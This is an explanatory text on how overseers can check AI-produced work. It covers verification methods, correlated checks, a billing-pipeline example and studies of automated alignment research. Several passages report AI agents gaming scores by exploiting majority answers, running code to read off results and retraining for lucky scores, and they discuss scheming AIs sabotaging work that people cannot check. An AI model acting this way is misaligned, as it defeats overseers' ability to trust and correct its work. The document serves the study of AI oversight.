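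2. Does the effect show soon? An overseer can wait three days to see where a hurricane goes, but not ten years to learn whether a diet works.
3. Is there a witness or a formal statement? If the AI can supply factors, a counterexample or a Lean proof, a quick check will settle the claim. The overseer then only has to make sure that it is the claim they care about.
4. Do the parts stand alone? If a mistake in one part leaves the others sound, the overseer can read the most important parts and sample the rest. If one wrong part ruins the whole, a clean sample is weak evidence.
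5. Is an independent producer available? If so, the overseer can have the whole task, or its most doubtful part, done again. A second copy of the same model is only partly independent.

Reversibility comes first because it affects how sure the overseer needs to be. Suppose accepting good work gains B, accepting bad work loses H, and rejecting work changes nothing. Accepting is then worthwhile on average if the probability that the work is good is higher than

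H / (B + H).

If H is nine times B, the overseer needs to be more than 90% sure. If a backup reduces H to half of B, being 33% sure is enough.

Work that is hard to undo also tends to be hard to test. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note he wrote for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to learn whether it works, but it may kill them. A petri dish test avoids that risk, but its results may not hold in people. An overseer therefore often has weaker evidence for irreversible decisions, even though those decisions need stronger evidence.

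The order is a guide for unfamiliar work. Someone who already has the factors of 8051 should just multiply them.

| Method | Overseer's effort | Delay | Skill needed | Main way to manipulate it | Verification asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check by using the result | Low for common effects, high for rare ones | Seconds to years | Choosing a measure that tracks what matters | Behaving well only in tests, or altering the measurements | Strong for quick, common effects |
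| Outcome check with a witness | Very low | Almost none | Knowing what the witness proves | Offering a witness for a slightly different claim | Very strong |
| Inspection by reading | Grows with length and difficulty | Hours to weeks | Often close to the producer's | Plausible but wrong steps, or gaps in the work record | Weak for routine work, stronger when the idea was hard to find |
| Inspection with a proof assistant | Low if experts have vetted the statement | Minutes to days | Reading formal statements | A wrong statement, an extra axiom or a bug in the checker | Very strong for the proof, weaker for the statement |
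| Replication | Low if an AI does the work | About as long as the original task | Setting the task and comparing results | Copying the first answer, or collusion | None in total effort, but it can save the overseer's time |

### What a second check adds

In the earlier example, only 5% of the work was good, and a piece that passed a check with a = 0.95 and b = 0.05 had a 50% chance of being good. A second check with the same pass rates helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table shows what happens to 2,000 pieces of work, 100 of them good, if the overseer accepts only those that pass both checks.

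| Relation between the two checks' mistakes | Good pieces accepted | Bad pieces accepted | Chance that an accepted piece is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 92 | 32 | 74% |
| Both checks pass exactly the same work | 95 | 95 | 50% |

In the middle row, the second check catches 95% of bad work in general, but only about two-thirds of the bad pieces that passed the first check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains that this happens because the bad work that passes the first check is the hardest for checks of that kind to catch.

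Each further check therefore adds less. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are right, each check catches 70% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one, and the checks' mistakes have a correlation of 0.3. An answer that passes five checks has a 95.3% chance of being right. Assuming the checks were independent would give 99.8%, which understates the chance that the answer is wrong about twentyfold.

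There may also be a limit to how much adding checks can help. If 5% of all work is good and 1% of bad work passes every check of a certain kind, then passing any number of these checks can raise the chance that a piece is good to at most 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84%. Another check can even lower that chance if it rejects good work more often than bad. If the remaining good pieces pass the next check 80% of the time and the remaining bad ones 90% of the time, a piece that had a 50% chance of being good has a 47% chance after it passes.

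These limits are a reason to vary the kind of check. Han recommends using a different family of models, a different source of evidence or an external tool, and cites a study of 14 open models that, on average, missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work. The models caught the same errors when they appeared to come from elsewhere. Two other papers found repeated errors. When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied an automatic checker of mathematical answers that tended to repeat its mistakes across a model's attempts at one question, so eight attempts gave about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

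An overseer can estimate the overlap by running both checks on the same known mistakes and counting how many pass both. Planted mistakes are a convenient start, but Han argues for using the AI's own, because a check may do well on invented errors and badly on those the AI tends to make. Every real mistake found after work has passed is therefore worth keeping.

The order of the checks affects how long they take. If five of 100 pieces of work are good, a three-minute check of every piece takes five hours and leaves about ten for a half-hour check, which takes another five hours. Giving all 100 pieces the longer check would take 50 hours.

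### Ten hours on the data pipeline

In the running example, an AI has changed a data pipeline that feeds a billing system and reports that errors fell from 4% of records to 3%. The overseer can correct a wrong bill and restore the old pipeline, so most mistakes are reversible. Their effects show within a billing period. No witness can prove that errors fell, but the overseer can check records one at a time, and a second AI can repeat the count. One reasonable way to spend ten hours is:

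| Hours | What the overseer does | Reason to stop or reject the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Saves the old version and practises restoring it | The old version does not come back intact |
| 0.5 | Counts the records going in and coming out | Records are missing |
| 1.5 | Runs both versions on 2,350 fresh records and looks up those on which they differ | The new version is not clearly better |
| 2 | Looks up 240 randomly chosen input records | Far more than 3% come out wrong |
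| 2 | Reads the changed code and the work record | The code discards hard cases, or the AI tried many changes and reported the best |
| 1.5 | Has another developer's model count the errors from the original records | The counts differ and nobody can explain why |
| 2 | Releases the change to a few customers and checks 240 of their bills | A customer gets a seriously wrong bill |

The overseer runs the quick checks first because a failure can make the slower ones unnecessary. If the record counts don't match, the overseer can send the change back after an hour.

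Comparing the two versions doesn't measure the new error rate, so the overseer also needs the sample of 240 to estimate it roughly. If seven of those records are wrong, the true rate is probably between 1% and 6%. That range rules out a disaster but is too wide to distinguish 3% from 4%. The sample has to come from the input, because a sample of the output would miss any records the new code discards.

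The second AI checks how the overseer and the first AI counted, and it shouldn't see the reported 3%. Reading the code is a check for faults that both counts might miss. These two checks are less likely to share mistakes than two readings of the code by similar models.

The small release can reveal faults that appear in real use but not in the test. If all 240 bills are right, the rate of wrong bills is probably below about 1.25%, so the plan could still miss a rare but serious fault. If a wrong bill could cut off someone's medical equipment, the overseer should drop the small release and spend those two hours simulating the dangerous cases, or keep the old pipeline. Counting the records is enough to check whether the pipeline loses any after this change, so a formal proof that it loses none would be worth the effort only if many future changes had to meet the same condition.

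### Alignment research as a hard case

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. For some of this work, most answers to the five questions are unfavourable. Wrongly concluding that an AI is safe might lead to irreversible harm that might not appear until after the AI's release.

Carlsmith asks how people could evaluate such research if AI systems did it as well as the best human experts. He distinguishes evaluating an AI's output from evaluating the process that produced it. This adds an option to the methods used so far, because one way to evaluate the process is to study how the same AI behaves on other tasks. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it will do on level 3.

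This inference fails if the AI is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal, because it could sabotage only the work that people can't check. Carlsmith therefore considers detecting scheming an especially important part of process-focused evaluation.

How well people can judge the output depends on the field, and Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. In the easiest, a single number shows whether the work succeeded, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. In the second, which he calls normal science, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Experiments and mathematics keep correcting these judgements, and he thinks scientists have a fairly good record of reaching agreement. The hardest is conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people have to judge a claim when they can only think and argue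 about it.

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it, not on how much insight it took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that experiments could test, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. By the same standard, an experiment on whether a training method reduces deception is empirical, while an argument about which dangers a far more capable AI would pose is conceptual, at least until someone finds a way to test it.

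Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the empirical work, and suggests using AI for that work to improve the checks on conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the AI's help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them. These experiments would show which checks work when someone knows the answer, but researchers would still have to rely partly on judgement to decide whether the same checks work when nobody does.

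### Three objections and the replies to them

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, even assuming that the AIs doing the research are not scheming. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe to release. The plan ends with an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming. They worry that this assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong without anyone intending it.

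Outcome checks are limited because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful AI. In other sciences, researchers can recover from poor judgement because later experiments expose it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through an invisible ether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. In a safety assessment, a catastrophe could be the first clear evidence of a mistake.

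Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that researchers have already found ways to measure progress in several areas. One is automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. This answers the objection for many current failures. But he accepts that people can still read and understand what today's models do. Once they can't, he expects alignment work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

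Inspection can also fail, because a solution for AI systems far beyond human ability may rest on concepts that people cannot follow. Even readable work can contain mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

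Leike and Carlsmith reply that the immediate goal is more modest than that. They want an AI that does alignment research about as well as people do. Leike expects that researchers can read its work, because it is in their own field, and hopes that such an AI could then solve the harder problem. This reply is reasonable for single pieces of human-level work, but it helps less with the volume that thousands of such AIs could produce, or with judging the step beyond human-level work. Leike also reports little progress on hard tasks that lack clear criteria, despite much effort in 2025.

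Replication is less informative because evidence from AI researchers is correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the overseer starts out thinking the next AI has a 50% chance of scheming. Each experiment always gives a reassuring result if the AI is safe, and does so half the time if it is scheming. If the experiments are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, all ten experiments would be reassuring even if the AI were scheming. Ten reassuring results then reduce the chance of scheming only to about 9%.

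Each of the ten papers could report its experiment correctly, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. That would expose chance findings, but it would not test a theory that every replication depends on.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two more direct remedies. Researchers could map how the uncertainties in different pieces of evidence depend on each other, as some engineers already do when they argue that a system is safe. Or an AI could condense a large body of research into a few new, especially informative studies that people would have time to check. A second AI would test the condensed version by using it to predict the conclusions of the original research. Asking an AI to pick the ten most important papers would be worse, because the overseer would have to trust its choice.

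An overseer can also give AI-made evidence less weight, knowing that some of it is bad. This guards against false confidence, but thousands of papers might then change the overseer's mind no more than a few dozen good ones would. Automated research used this way could be fairly safe and still achieve much less than you would expect from its volume.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

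Two experiments from 2026 tested AI agents on alignment problems with measurable results. In the first, reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

The agents tried to maximise the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

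PGR = (trained strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score).

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, the strong model could reach 80%, and training with the teacher brings it to 75%. The strong model has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. In five more days, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

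This score came from one set of chat tasks, so the researchers tried the two best methods elsewhere.

| Where researchers tried the methods | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tasks that the agents had not used | PGR of 0.94 | PGR of 0.75 |
| Coding tasks that the agents had not used | PGR of 0.47 | Worse than the weak teacher |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system | No statistically significant gain | Not tried |

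The gains therefore held fully in one new setting and partly in another, but there was no measurable gain in the setting closest to practical use. Anthropic thinks this last result may be because the scoring method was simple and only one idea was tried, but it also thinks the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

Some agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another had to train a model to predict whether code was correct, and found that it could run the code and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. In the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. The results support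 this conclusion for problems with a clear score, provided that someone checks how the agents earned their scores.

A second experiment, in August 2026, used more measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open-weight models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each kind, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score was the geometric mean, across those benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Closing 80%, 80% and 0% of the gaps on three benchmarks would give an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring a benchmark.

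According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks that set their score. The gains also held on other measures:

- The best-scoring method for each kind of misbehaviour beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For power seeking and privacy, this was an unused part of a benchmark they had worked on, which is a weaker test than a new one.
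- The selected methods did better on almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit that invents new scenarios to provoke misbehaviour.
- The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

When the agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Several measures, at least one of them hidden from the AI, gave the researchers much better evidence than a single score would have.

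The side effects are harder to judge. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions, but instruction-following still fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse but not a considerable loss.

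A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent trained the same model again to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues found no cheating behind the methods they reported, though they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The agents also outscored ideas from 28 human researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts.

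In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is less convincing than the Petri results for the small models because the agents here were trying to improve the Petri score itself.

Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that a benchmark rather than a fallible human judge decided whether each method worked. That removes one source of error from the daily work, but people still had to choose the benchmarks, and a new or rare kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark. In Carlsmith's terms, both experiments turned alignment research into work with a single number to improve. They are good evidence that AI can do such work, but they didn't test whether anyone could check an AI's conceptual arguments about safety.

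### When every check is weak

An overseer who cannot test, follow or reproduce a piece of work has five options left, and can combine some of them.

It is usually best to start by asking the AI to put its work in a form that is easier to check, because the AI does most of the extra work. It can formalize a theorem in Lean, divide a long plan into stages, or replace a general claim with a prediction that the overseer can test next month. The overseer has to watch for the AI substituting a different claim that is easier to check. For example, an AI that cannot show that a system is safe may show instead that the system passed 500 tests.

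The overseer can also accept only the reversible part of a proposal. If an AI proposes a new way to train models, trying it on a small model in an isolated system commits nobody to using it on a large one. This lowers H, so weaker evidence is enough. But a series of reversible steps can lead to an irreversible position. For example, a company that kept last year's software may be unable to return to it if everyone who knew how to run it has left. The overseer should therefore practise restoring the earlier system from time to time, as well as keeping a backup.

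Waiting makes sense if the overseer can name what they expect to learn, such as the result of a trial or an expert's verdict. Otherwise, waiting only postpones the same decision. It can also do harm if others go ahead. Carlsmith lists a long global pause in AI development as an alternative to automating alignment research, but considers it unwise to count on one.

If the work cannot wait, the overseer may have to rely on the AI's record on tasks that people can check. After 300 such tasks without a serious failure, the rate of serious failures on similar tasks is probably below 1%. But the tasks people can't check may be harder. An AI that gets 98% of easy tasks and 90% of medium ones right will probably do worse than 90% on hard ones, and the overseer can't tell from those two figures how much worse. The record is more useful if the checked tasks are about as difficult as the unchecked ones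 and the AI can't tell which are which. Even then, a good record is a reason to trust the AI's work on average, but it can't show that a particular piece is sound.

The overseer's remaining option is to refuse, but this wastes good work, and someone less careful may use the same work anyway. Refusing can also cause harm, for instance when the work is a treatment for a patient who will die without it, so the overseer should compare the risk of approving with what will happen if they refuse. In the example of the ten papers, an overseer who allowed for the shared theory would put the chance that the new AI is safe at about 91%. If releasing a scheming AI would do 99 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, then by the earlier formula the overseer would need to be more than 99% sure that the AI is safe, so they should refuse to approve the release.
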